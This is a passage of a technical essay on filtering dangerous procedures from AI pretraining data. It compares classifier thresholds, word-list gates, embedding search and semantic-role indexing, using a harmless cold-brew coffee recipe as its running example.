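Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 returned nearly three fifths of the removed documents to the training data. These documents scored as more likely harmless than dangerous, but not as clearly harmless. Many would be false positives, such as non-technical pages about the pandemic, but some would probably be dangerous pages in a form that was rare in the classifier's training data.

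The threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of all pretraining documents, or about 11% of those the blocklist had escalated. The Llama model that labelled the classifier's web examples marked a similar share of escalated web pages as target content. The classifier therefore seems to be about as strict as the Llama model at this threshold, although it may not have removed the same pages.

A threshold of 0.0105 may look extreme, but it can be reasonable if a missed page is much worse than a wrongly removed one. Suppose the score p is the true probability that a page belongs to the target, a missed target page costs M, and the loss of a harmless page costs F. Removing the page is the better choice when the expected cost of keeping it is higher:

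p × M > (1 − p) × F

The best threshold is therefore F / (F + M). A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, and 0.0105 implies that missing a dangerous page is about 94 times worse than removing a harmless one. A developer who thinks it is a thousand times worse would need a threshold of about 0.001.

O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing data, rather than deriving one this way, and they deliberately did little further tuning. The calculation also requires scores that are accurate probabilities. Classifiers don't always produce these, and taking the maximum over many chunks pushes the scores up. Thresholds from different classifiers therefore aren't comparable, so the higher threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, 0.939, doesn't mean that they were more lenient.

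Dual-use pages make the choice harder because the harm from keeping one depends on who uses the model. Rathi and Radford point out that developers of dual-use filters ultimately care about what a model does for its users, which differs from what it knows.

Lowering the threshold can't fix every miss. Even at zero, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier would remove only the documents that the blocklist had escalated.

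### Why the word list limits the classifier

The recall of a cascade is the product of the recalls of its stages:

cascade recall = gate recall × classifier recall on the target pages that pass the gate

The gate is the first stage, here the word list, and a page "passes" when the gate sends it to the classifier. The classifier can only catch target pages that pass, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the gate's. Adding stages lowers recall further. For example, three stages that each catch 90% of the target pages they receive have a combined recall of 73%.

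In the cold-brew example from the first table, a gate that requires two of the words "coffee", "beans" and "grounds" sends the original recipe, the reordered one and the farming news to the classifier. A perfect classifier would then return the farming news to the corpus, raising precision from 67% to 100%. Recall would stay at 33%, because four of the six target pages (the paraphrase, the version without nouns and both halves of the split recipe) never reach the classifier.

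A larger example, with invented numbers, compares different gates. Suppose a corpus of a million pages contains 1,000 cold-brew recipes, 600 in the usual words and 400 paraphrased. The classifier flags 95% of the ordinary recipes it receives, 85% of the paraphrases and 1% of the harmless pages. The word gate escalates 580 ordinary recipes, 20 paraphrases and 80,000 harmless pages. A lightweight learned classifier used as a gate escalates 580 ordinary recipes, 300 paraphrases and 100,000 harmless pages.

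| Design | Recipes that reach the classifier | Recipes removed | Recall | Harmless pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word gate | 600 | 568 | 57% | 800 |
| Learned gate | 880 | 806 | 81% | 1,000 |
| No gate | 1,000 | 910 | 91% | 9,990 |

With the word gate, improving the classifier hardly helps. Even a perfect one would raise recall only from 57% to 60%.

A developer might not notice the problem if all the test pages used the usual words, because the cascade would flag 551 of every 600 and appear to have a recall of 92%. The 98% recall that O'Brien and colleagues measured for their blocklist could be misleading in the same way. They did not measure how accurately their filters classified the full corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard.

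Models trained on the filtered data scored close to chance on some tests of the unwanted knowledge, which is indirect evidence that recall was high enough. It is good evidence that the filter caught most of the text from which a model could learn those answers. But the blocklist and the questions draw on the same collection of papers, so the tests may be weak evidence about knowledge that is worded differently.

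How much this matters depends on the subject. A technical paper in a specialist field can hardly avoid using two of the 6,178 listed terms, so a word gate may miss very few papers. Plain instructions for a beginner can avoid the terms much more easily, and they are closer to what a filter for dangerous procedures needs to find.

### Three ways around the gate

The most direct remedy is to remove the gate and run the classifier on every page, as Chen and colleagues did with their small fine-tuned classifier. Doing this in *Deep Ignorance* would have meant running ModernBERT on about twelve times as many documents. It would also produce more false positives, as the last row of the table shows, though the 9,990 harmless pages flagged are only about 1% of that imaginary corpus.

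Removing the gate might not be enough if nearly all the target examples used to train the classifier contain blocklisted terms. In the *Deep Ignorance* training data, the web examples all came from pages that the blocklist had flagged, and the 98% recall suggests that nearly all the other target examples also contained at least two listed terms. The harmless examples included texts on subjects such as law and economics, where those terms are rare. A classifier could learn that a page without the terms is harmless, and would then give a low score to a paraphrase that avoids them, even with the gate removed. The developer would need to add target examples written in plain language, without the listed terms, before expecting much benefit from removing the gate.

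A remedy that needs less compute is to replace the word list with a fast learned classifier such as FastText and give it a very low threshold. The classifier adds up weak evidence from many ordinary words, so a paraphrase can score above most of the corpus without containing any distinctive term. The developer can then lower the threshold until the second stage has as many pages as it can handle. A word list doesn't allow this for pages that score zero, because it can't rank them. The developer could also keep the word list and escalate any page that either method flags, so that the second stage still gets every page the word list would have caught. The classifier needs plain-language training examples too, or it will do little more than detect the same terms as the word list, only more slowly.

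The third remedy is to run the classifier on a random sample of the pages that the word gate did not escalate, and have people check whatever it flags. In the example, the gate misses 400 recipes among the roughly 919,000 pages it does not escalate. A sample of 1,000 of those pages would most likely contain no recipes, while a sample of 10,000 would contain about four. The classifier would probably flag three or four of those, along with about 100 harmless pages, so the human check is essential.

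Sampling unflagged pages removes very few recipes by itself, but it can reveal that the filter is missing some. Chen and colleagues manually reviewed documents that their filter had flagged and found that the documents matched the target. Such a review can find false positives, but only a search of the unflagged pages can find missed recipes. Any recipes found there are also the training examples that a learned filter needs.

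## Searching by meaning with embeddings

Training a classifier takes thousands of labelled examples, but a search can start from one. A developer who finds a missed cold-brew recipe can use it as a query to search the corpus for other versions. The results depend on how the program measures similarity between two texts.

### Matching sequences of words

The simplest measure counts the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that two texts share. For example, "in cold water" is a 3-gram. Developers often use long n-grams to check whether test questions have leaked into training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) reports that GPT-3's developers treated a shared 13-gram as a leak, while GPT-4's developers used 50 shared characters.

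To find near-copies of whole pages, a program can compare their complete sets of n-grams. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

J = (n-grams found in both pages) / (n-grams found in at least one of them)

Computing J for every pair of pages in a large corpus would take far too long, so developers estimate it with MinHash. A hash function converts each n-gram into an arbitrary number, always the same one for the same n-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals J, their Jaccard similarity. If the program repeats this with 100 hash functions and the smallest numbers match for 80 of them, J is about 80%. The program can then group pages by these numbers and compare only pages in the same group.

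The table compares several pages with the original cold-brew recipe, using 3-grams and ignoring punctuation. The first is a new page that copies the recipe but has "fourteen hours" instead of "twelve".

| Page | 3-grams shared with the original | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with a different time | 9 | 60% |
| Version without the usual nouns | 5 | 24% |
| Version in another order | 4 | 15% |
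| Paraphrase | 0 | 0% |
| Farming news | 0 | 0% |

The altered copy scores only 60% because the recipe is short. On a page of 500 words, changing one word would leave the similarity at about 99%. N-grams also do better than the blocklist on the farming news, which scores zero because it has the right vocabulary but none of the recipe's phrases. But the paraphrase also scores zero, so no threshold can separate it from the news. The 13-word rule would miss all three rewordings, since none shares more than seven consecutive words with the original.

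### Embedding search, step by step

An embedding search compares lists of numbers instead of words:

1. A program cuts the corpus into passages.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into an embedding, often a list of about a thousand numbers.
3. The same encoder turns the known recipe into an embedding, and the program measures how close each passage is to it.
4. The program retrieves the closest passages.
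5. A stronger language model reads each retrieved passage alongside the recipe and decides whether they match.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the original recipe has the invented embedding (2, 1, 2), the paraphrase has (2, 2, 1) and the farming news has (2, −2, 1). Each has length 3, so the cosine between the recipe and the paraphrase is (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3), or 0.89, and between the recipe and the news it is (4 − 2 + 2) / (3 × 3), or 0.44. Unlike the n-gram measure, the cosine ranks the paraphrase well above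 the news.

Comparing the query with every passage gives exact results but is slow on a large corpus. An approximate search saves time by sorting the embeddings into clusters in advance. With a million passages in 1,000 equal clusters, the program could compare the query with the 1,000 cluster centres, pick the ten nearest clusters and search only the 10,000 passages inside them. It would miss any paraphrase in the other 990 clusters.

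The final judge has an advantage over the encoder because it reads the query and the passage together. The encoder summarises each passage before the query is chosen, so its summary may omit the detail that matters. However, this is still a cascade, so the judge cannot recover passages that the search missed.

### Reworded test questions

The best-studied use of such searches is detecting benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. This is similar to finding dangerous procedures because in both cases the developer has a list of known items, and the corpus may contain reworded versions of them.

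Yang and colleagues showed that reworded questions matter. They had a language model rephrase the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the results. Its score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. They then tested several ways of detecting the rephrased questions, using pairs of which half were a question and its rephrasing and half were random. The table gives F1 scores for three subjects:

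| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram matching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from a question-answering encoder | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual encoder | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embedding search, then a language model as judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The zeros occur partly because Yang and colleagues rejected rephrasings that an n-gram check still caught. The embedding results are more informative. The multilingual encoder scored 0.111 on the rephrased history questions, finding only a handful of them, but it did well on the other subjects. Adding a judge made the results much more consistent.

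Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for duplicates already in a training corpus. They chose Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They embedded 1% of its pretraining data and all its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, then computed the cosine similarity between every embedded passage and every item in four benchmarks.

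For two programming benchmarks, MBPP and the harder CodeForces, they had a Gemini model judge passages from the most similar 0.1%, up to 100 per benchmark item from each of five datasets. A passage counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test problem. This definition is broader than paraphrase because it includes harder problems that contain the test problem.

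Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Standard methods would have removed very few of the duplicate pairs:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, plus 13-gram matching | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52% | 0.27% |
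| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages may somewhat understate how well string matching works, since Olmo's developers had already run a filter of this kind and removed some of the easy cases. But they show that many reworded copies can survive standard cleaning even when nobody is trying to hide them.

A model can also learn from the surviving copies. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples each, of which 500 were rewritten murder mysteries from a reasoning test called MuSR. Each of 125 mysteries appeared in four rewritten forms, an amount based on their estimate of how common duplicates are in real data. After ten passes through the examples, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on *other* MuSR mysteries than models trained without the rewrites. For Olmo 3, part of this gap came from a drop in the comparison model's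 score. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, paraphrases hardly helped. A model may therefore learn as much from a paraphrased procedure as from the original, but the effect seems to vary with the material, and ten passes over a small dataset are quite different from pretraining.

Filtering is harder than measuring contamination in one respect, because a filter has to find every copy of a procedure, while one duplicate is enough to count a benchmark item as contaminated. Popular recipes have thousands of copies, and those with the usual wording could fill the top 100 results and crowd out paraphrases. The developer can reduce this problem by removing near-copies first, retrieving more passages, or using each paraphrase found as another query.

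The search also needs a suitable query. Benchmark researchers can draw queries from the complete test, but nobody has a complete list of dangerous procedures. A search that starts from cold-brew recipes will probably find more of them, but it can't be expected to find an unlisted procedure for something else.

### Similar subject, similar wording

A high cosine similarity often means only that two texts are about the same subject. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for copies of logic-grid puzzles, they found some exact copies, but most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. For the programming benchmarks, almost no matches with a similarity below 0.35 were real duplicates, and 15–40% of those above 0.8 were not duplicates either. A history of cold brew might likewise be closer to a cold-brew recipe than a differently worded recipe is, although these studies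 did not compare instructions with other writing on the same subject.

Removing everything above some similarity threshold would therefore delete a lot of harmless text, and it might bring little benefit. Training on the non-duplicate passages most similar to MuSR changed the model's score from 66.0% to 68.6% in one case and 65.3% in another, while training on duplicates raised it to about 86%. However, the closest non-duplicates had a similarity of only about 0.4, so this is weak evidence about text that nearly matches.

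Similarity also depends heavily on wording. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a software check that used embeddings to decide whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the two full sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

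The underlying problem is that reversing an instruction may change only one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. Frias tested this with pairs of texts in which the reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and the restatements about 6%. His measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful restatement scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, so 0.5 is chance. In 13 of 18 comparisons, the AUROC was exactly 0, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every restatement.

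But embeddings do contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal word overlap, the two best encoder set-ups reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. He used only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, and the texts were short instructions rather than web pages.

For a filter, retrieving a page that tells readers *never* to steep the grounds in cold water for twelve hours is hardly a mistake, because the page still contains the steps. The low scores of faithful restatements are more worrying, because word lists already miss those pages. The cold-brew paraphrase, for example, shares only "the", "in", "water" and "for" with the original.

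Lowering the threshold would help with paraphrases, but no single threshold suits all material. In Frias's tests, the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem across subjects, where a threshold of 0.8 may work for algebra questions but miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 produces many false positives in algebra. This is a good reason to retrieve a fixed number of passages for each query and leave the decision to a judge.

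The judge makes mistakes too. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their first judge against human labels and found that it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case or component of the corpus problem. They also trained a smaller model to imitate their judges. On a validation set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, it had a precision of 97% and a recall of 84%. If only 1% of the pairs were duplicates and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 52%, because there would be many more non-duplicates to misjudge for each duplicate. Developers using such a model on a real corpus may need another check before deleting anything.

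### A recipe inside a long passage

Passage length matters because the encoder produces one embedding for the whole passage. Suppose, as a simplification, that this embedding is an average of one embedding for the recipe and another for an unrelated travel story, and that the two are at right angles and equally long. If the recipe makes up a share f of the passage, the passage's similarity to the recipe is:

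f / √(f² + (1 − f)²)

With simple averaging, the similarity is 0.71 for a passage that is half recipe but only 0.11 for one that is a tenth recipe. Real encoders don't just average and may give more weight to distinctive sentences, but a recipe in the middle of a long story is still likely to be harder to find.

Very short passages can split a recipe, just as a classifier's chunks can. Developers also tend to discard very short passages. Spiesberger and colleagues kept only passages of 50 to 2,048 tokens, so the original cold-brew recipe, at 14 words, would be too short. Using passages of several lengths would avoid much of this trouble but would require computing and storing more embeddings.

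Another experiment suggests that encoders can be bad at representing one relevant detail among many. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) made up 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes. Every query asked who likes a particular thing, and two documents contained the answer. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best one found less than 60% of the correct documents with its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents and the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

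BM25, a traditional search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, scored almost perfectly on the large version. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for a Qwen3 embedding model. Word matching and embeddings seem to fail on different texts, so a developer could reasonably send the results of both to the judge.

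Weller and colleagues blame part of the failure on the number of dimensions, which is the number of numbers in an embedding. They consider a very demanding search system, in which every possible set of k passages out of n must be the top result for some query. Each passage in the set must also score at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. Every set then needs its own query embedding, and these embeddings have to lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points can lie that far apart in d dimensions, which gives the bound:

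d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. With a million passages and γ = 0.1, sets of 100 passages require at least 425 dimensions, and sets of 1,000 require at least 3,296. Web-scale search mostly uses embeddings with fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

This limit probably matters little for filtering, because a filter starts from a fixed list of known procedures and doesn't need to retrieve every conceivable set of passages. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that if each query has at most k relevant passages in a corpus of n, roughly k × log n dimensions can separate relevant from irrelevant passages almost as well as any number could. The required number of dimensions therefore grows slowly with the corpus. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for their 46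 documents if an algorithm adjusts the embeddings directly, yet real encoders with many more dimensions failed. A filter's weak point is therefore more likely to be the encoder's training than its number of dimensions.

### Word order and roles

"Add water to coffee" and "add coffee to water" contain the same four words, so comparing single words can't distinguish them, but they share no 3-grams. An embedding might place them very close together, although the difference can matter in a procedure.

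*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset to test this kind of distinction. It contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The best models trained on earlier datasets were right less than 40% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports a similar drop for BERT, a language model that many encoders build on. BERT scored 91.3% on ordinary question pairs and 32.2% on a PAWS set of 677 pairs, apparently because it had learned that questions with the same words usually mean the same thing.

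Training can correct much of this. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to 85%, except in models that use little context beyond neighbouring words. FastText would presumably be an exception too.

The PAWS results come from models that classify pairs of sentences, so they don't directly measure embedding search. The task may be harder for an encoder because it processes each sentence separately, but current encoders are also much stronger than the models of 2019. Frias tested current encoders on negation, obligations and quantities, which are related problems, but not on swapped roles.

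*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tests whether encoders can detect role swaps. A program converts a sentence such as "The snake bites the tiger" into a diagram of who does what to whom, swaps the two animals, and turns the diagram back into a sentence. The result, "The tiger bites the snake", shares more words with the original than a paraphrase such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" does. An encoder passes if it still places the paraphrase closer to the original.

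For a filter, confusing the two coffee sentences mostly lowers precision. The search may retrieve harmless pages that use the same materials differently, which the judge then has to reject. Recall also falls if those pages fill the list of results before the search reaches a real paraphrase. A search that compared each action and what it is done to could rank such pages lower.

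## Indexing actions and their participants

A program can easily tell "add water to coffee" from "add coffee to water" if it records which liquid moves and where it goes. Linguists call such a record a predicate-argument structure. The predicate is the word for the action, usually a verb, and its arguments are the phrases for the participants. Semantic role labelling automatically extracts these structures from sentences. *Combination Strategies for Semantic Role Labeling* (Surdeanu, Màrquez and colleagues, 2007) describes it as detecting "who did what to whom, when and where".

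### From a sentence to its roles

Many role labellers learn from PropBank, which began as about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* in which annotators marked the arguments of each verb. Here is how its roles might apply to "Maria steeped the grounds in cold water for twelve hours":

| Role | Usual meaning | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| ARG0 | Whoever does the action | Maria |
| ARG1 | Whatever the action affects | the grounds |
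| ARGM-LOC | Place | in cold water |
| ARGM-TMP | Time | for twelve hours |

The numbered roles go up to ARG5, and their exact meaning depends on the verb. ARG2 is often a recipient or an instrument, and for some verbs it might be the liquid. Roles don't depend on word order, so Maria is still ARG0 in "the grounds were steeped by Maria". ARG1 is water in one of the two sentences about adding and coffee in the other.

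A typical labeller is a small language model that reads a sentence together with one of its verbs. It tags each word as the beginning of an argument of that verb, the continuation of one, or neither, and makes a separate pass for each verb. In *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026) tested their labeller on 11,289 sentences, which took 32,617 passes, or about three per sentence.

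### Building the index

Nobody seems to have published a filter for dangerous text that searches a whole corpus by actions and participants. The index described here is therefore a proposal, although researchers have built most of its parts for other purposes. A program could build it as follows:

1. A role labeller extracts the verbs and their arguments from every sentence.
2. The program reduces each verb to its dictionary form and each argument to its main noun, so "steeped the coarse grounds" becomes "steep" and "grounds".
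3. It replaces words with the names of classes. "Mill" becomes "grind", "soak" becomes "steep", "arabica" becomes "beans" and "half a day" becomes "12 hours".
4. It stores each action as a key, such as steep(grounds, water, 12 hours), along with the address of the page.
5. It links the keys on each page according to which step must come before which.

Loureiro and Jorge (2018), in *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling*, did much of this for a billion words of Wikipedia. They ran a role labeller over the text, reduced the verbs and arguments in the same way, and recorded which words occurred in which role of which verb. "Eat|ARG0", for example, contains the words for things that eat. The result covered 155,183 words and 18,179 verb-role combinations, and they built it to measure how similar words are.

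Storing each role separately also helps a filter, because a search can then find a page that describes someone steeping coffee grounds even if it omits the water or the time. But Loureiro and Jorge discarded words and roles that occurred fewer than 100 times. A filter for rare procedures would need to keep them, since a rare material may be the best clue on the page.

The classes could come partly from existing dictionaries such as FrameNet, which groups words that describe the same kind of event and lists the participants in each. The developer still has to decide how broad the classes should be. If "grounds", "tea leaves" and "almonds" all became "plant material", the index would catch more of the unusual wordings of the coffee recipe, but also many other recipes.

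The program can start by assuming that a page gives steps in the order the reader should do them, unless words such as "last" or "before that" indicate otherwise. The materials also help establish the order, because grinding must produce the coffee grounds before anyone can steep them. Tu, Rim and colleagues (2022), in *Dense Paraphrasing for Textual Enrichment*, had annotators record what each action in a recipe produces. In one recipe, apples become peeled apples, then wedges, then part of a cake. A program that kept such a record for coffee could link "grind" to "steep" even if the page mentioned steeping first.

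### Matching a query

The query for cold brew has three keys and two links:

grind(beans) → steep(grounds, water, 12 hours) → strain(coffee)

The original recipe says only "Strain", so the developer has filled in the coffee by hand. A simple score for a page could use these rules:

- key score = matching items / items in the query's key, counting the action as an item, or 0 if the action is missing
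- overlap = the average of the key scores
- order = the share of links the page respects, out of those whose two steps both occur on the page
- score = overlap × order

The rewordings in the first table are harder to match than the original. Harmless recipes with similar steps are good tests for false matches. One explains how to make almond milk: "Soak the almonds in cold water for twelve hours. Grind them and strain." Another explains how to make cold-brew tea: "Steep the leaves in cold water for twelve hours, then strain."

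Suppose the labeller finds all the actions. Suppose the program works out that the powder in the paraphrase is ground coffee and treats "pour through a sieve" as straining, but can't tell on any page what goes through the sieve.

| Page | grind | steep | strain | Overlap | Order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Another order | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
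| Without the usual nouns | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Cold-brew tea | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Almond milk | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

In the paraphrase, for example, both items of grind(beans) match, as do all four items of the steeping key and one of the two items of strain(coffee). The overlap is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83. Both links are in the right order, so the final score is also 0.83.

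The almond page has all three actions, along with the water and the twelve hours. It has the same overlap as the recipe without the usual nouns, because a missing participant lowers the overlap as much as a wrong one. The order of the actions separates the two. Almond milk requires soaking before grinding, so the almond page matches only one of the two order links and its score falls to 0.29.

This only works if the program orders the steps by when they happen. In the reordered recipe, straining appears first and grinding last, so a program that ordered the steps by their position in the text would find both links reversed and give the page a score of 0.

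Matching sequences of three words produces almost the opposite ranking. The almond page shares four sequences with the original recipe (a Jaccard similarity of 21%), while the paraphrase shares none. In this small example, any threshold between 0.42 and 0.58 would separate the three coffee recipes from the other two pages. Real pages would be messier, and the program would make many more mistakes than we assume here.

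### How accurate role labellers are

Researchers usually report the F1 score of a role labeller. Scores from the main recent studies vary enormously:

| System | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small encoder trained for the task | OntoNotes, a standard collection | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained for the task | News | 89.1% |
| The same model | Text from outside its training domain | 81.1% |
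| Llama 3 8B without this training | News | 2.2% |
| ChatGPT from May 2023, with three examples in the prompt | News | 40.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with a grammatical analysis in the prompt | OntoNotes | 44.3% |

The DeBERTa and gpt-oss results come from Youm and colleagues. The Llama results come from *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and the ChatGPT result comes from *Potential and Limitations of LLMs in Capturing Structured Semantics* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024). The tests differ in difficulty, and ChatGPT had the advantage of being told which verb to analyse, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between models with and without special training is far too large to be explained by these differences in testing.

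Besides training their Llama model, Li, Chen and colleagues used a program to look up a description of each candidate verb's meaning and possible roles and add it to the prompt. The model also checked and corrected its own answers. On a Chinese test set, the F1 score of a similarly trained model fell from 88.3% to 80.4% without any of these aids.

Untrained models may score low because they don't know PropBank's conventions, such as the difference between a manner and a general modifier, rather than because they misunderstand sentences. When Cheng and colleagues gave 20 examples to five university students without training in the task, the students scored 70.1%, compared with 48.5% for ChatGPT on the same examples. None of these studies tested the strongest language models now available, which would probably do better.

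The scoring is also strict. In the tests by Li, Chen and colleagues, an argument counts as correct only if its verb, its role and its position in the text all match the human annotation exactly. On OntoNotes the position includes both ends of the phrase, so a labeller that marks "the grounds" instead of "the coarse grounds" gets no credit, although the index would store "grounds" either way. A gentler measure is the Dice coefficient:

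Dice = 2 × shared words / (words in one phrase + words in the other)

It would give this answer 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8.

Even so, if a labeller got each argument right 87% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three arguments of the steeping key right only 66% of the time. An index that required exact matches would therefore miss many pages with ordinary wording. Partial credit for each key makes the search less sensitive to labelling errors.

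Labellers may be especially likely to miss a procedure's conditions, such as the cold water and the twelve hours in the cold-brew recipe. Youm and colleagues compared the arguments missed by their BERT-based labeller with those missed by an older one. Modifiers, which include time, place and manner, made up about 48% of the differences.

The drop from 89.1% to 81.1% outside the training domain is another reason for caution. Recipes and forum posts are quite unlike financial news, which seldom gives instructions for physical tasks such as grinding. These scores also measure only roles within sentences, not how well a program could recover the order of steps.

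### Steps without a clear action or object

The sentence "A coarse grind and a twelve-hour steep in cold water give a smooth drink" contains two recipe steps, but both are written as nouns ("grind" and "steep") and the only verb is "give". A labeller that looks only for verbs would store nothing useful. Nouns can also be predicates, and annotated collections exist for them, but Youm and colleagues restricted their labeller to verbs. Its F1 score therefore doesn't measure how well an index would handle steps written as nouns.

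Instructions also omit many participants. Tu and colleagues annotated 1,000 recipes containing about 14,000 events. They found 18,000 participants and results stated in the text and 15,000 more that a reader has to infer. Some of the inferred ones were mentioned earlier and then left out, such as the coffee in "Strain". Others are implied by the verb, such as the sieve. An ordinary labeller would miss nearly half of all participants and results even if it labelled every visible argument perfectly.

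Some omissions matter more than others. *Argument Linking* (Gantt, 2021), a survey of research on finding participants in other sentences, explains FrameNet's distinction. "We arrived" leaves out a destination that the listener can identify from context, while "I was eating" leaves out food that the listener doesn't need to identify. For a filter, "Strain" is like "We arrived", because the missing object determines whether the page is about coffee or almonds.

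Recovering the object often means searching earlier sentences, which has been difficult. Gantt describes a 2010 contest in which programs had to find missing participants in Sherlock Holmes stories. The best system found about 1% of them. It considered only nouns, pronouns and noun phrases as candidates, so it could have found at most 20% even with perfect choices. A 2012 system reached an F1 score of 19%. These systems are old, and detective stories differ from recipes, but Li, Chen and colleagues still listed labelling across whole documents as an open problem in 2025.

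Newer research on cooking is more encouraging. In *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions*, Batra, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2025) annotated 231 cooking videos with 2,545 actions. Each annotation gives the verb, the ingredients it affects, and the ingredients they are combined with. For example, if "add sliced tomatoes" follows "add cucumber to the bowl", the annotation records that the tomatoes are combined with the cucumber. Models received the verbs and had to predict both sets of ingredients.

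GPT-4o performed poorly on the unstated ingredients. Batra and colleagues then trained a much smaller Qwen model on about 2,500 recipes that GPT-4o had labelled from their written steps. The smaller model's F1 score was 17% higher than GPT-4o's for unstated ingredients that an action affects, and 14.7% higher for unstated ingredients that the action combines with them. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. They suggest that a developer could train a small model to fill in missing objects, but the training would require labelled procedures from the relevant subject, since a model trained on recipes may not identify what is missing from other kinds of procedures.

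Very general verbs are another problem. Almost any recipe may contain add(water), so a match on this key is weak evidence. The program can give rarer keys more weight:

weight = log(pages in the corpus / pages with the key)

With natural logarithms and a million pages, a key that appears on 20,000 pages gets a weight of 3.9, and one that appears on 500 gets 7.6. Loureiro and Jorge used a related measure that compares how often a word and a role occur together to how often they would by chance.

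Weighting doesn't help if the general verb replaces the specific one. In the second half of the split recipe, the reader fills the jar with cold water and leaves it for twelve hours. This steeps the coffee, but the keys would be fill(jar, water) and leave(jar, 12 hours), and neither would match. A rule could combine them into a steeping key, but developers would have to write or learn such rules for many actions.

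Tables often have no verbs, and a role labeller needs sentences. A row with the entries "cold water", "12 hours" and "coarse" may still be enough for someone who knows what the columns mean. Pictures matter less for a model that trains only on text, since it can't learn from photographs outside its corpus. For a model that also trains on images or video, a text index would miss whatever the pictures add. Batra and colleagues give examples in which even a person needs the video to know which mixture a step refers to.

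### Asking a language model to list the steps

A large language model can avoid several of these problems if a developer asks it to list the steps on a page. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, did this for harmless procedures on the web. They started with 980,000 pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials, spread over 14 topics, and processed them in five stages:

1. GPT-4.1 decided whether a page contained a procedure with steps in sequence, and extracted the goal and the steps.
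2. Simple rules removed procedures with fewer than five or more than fifteen steps, and those with very repetitive wording.
3. GPT-4.1 removed unsuitable procedures, such as those that depended on a particular brand or on clicking through a website.
4. It rewrote each goal more precisely and listed the materials.
5. It checked the result once more for nonsense.

This produced 351,162 procedures from 189,000 websites and cost $5,717. The output has nearly everything the index needs, including a goal, materials and ordered steps.

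Chang and colleagues wanted clean examples for testing and training models, so they could discard anything doubtful. A filter that discarded candidates as freely could miss dangerous procedures. The rule about five steps would remove the cold-brew recipe, which has three, and a procedure that names a brand can still be dangerous. A developer who reused the pipeline for filtering would want to keep the extraction stage and drop or loosen most of the later ones.

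Chang and colleagues also tried other types of page. They report how many pages still had a procedure after the first stage and after the third:

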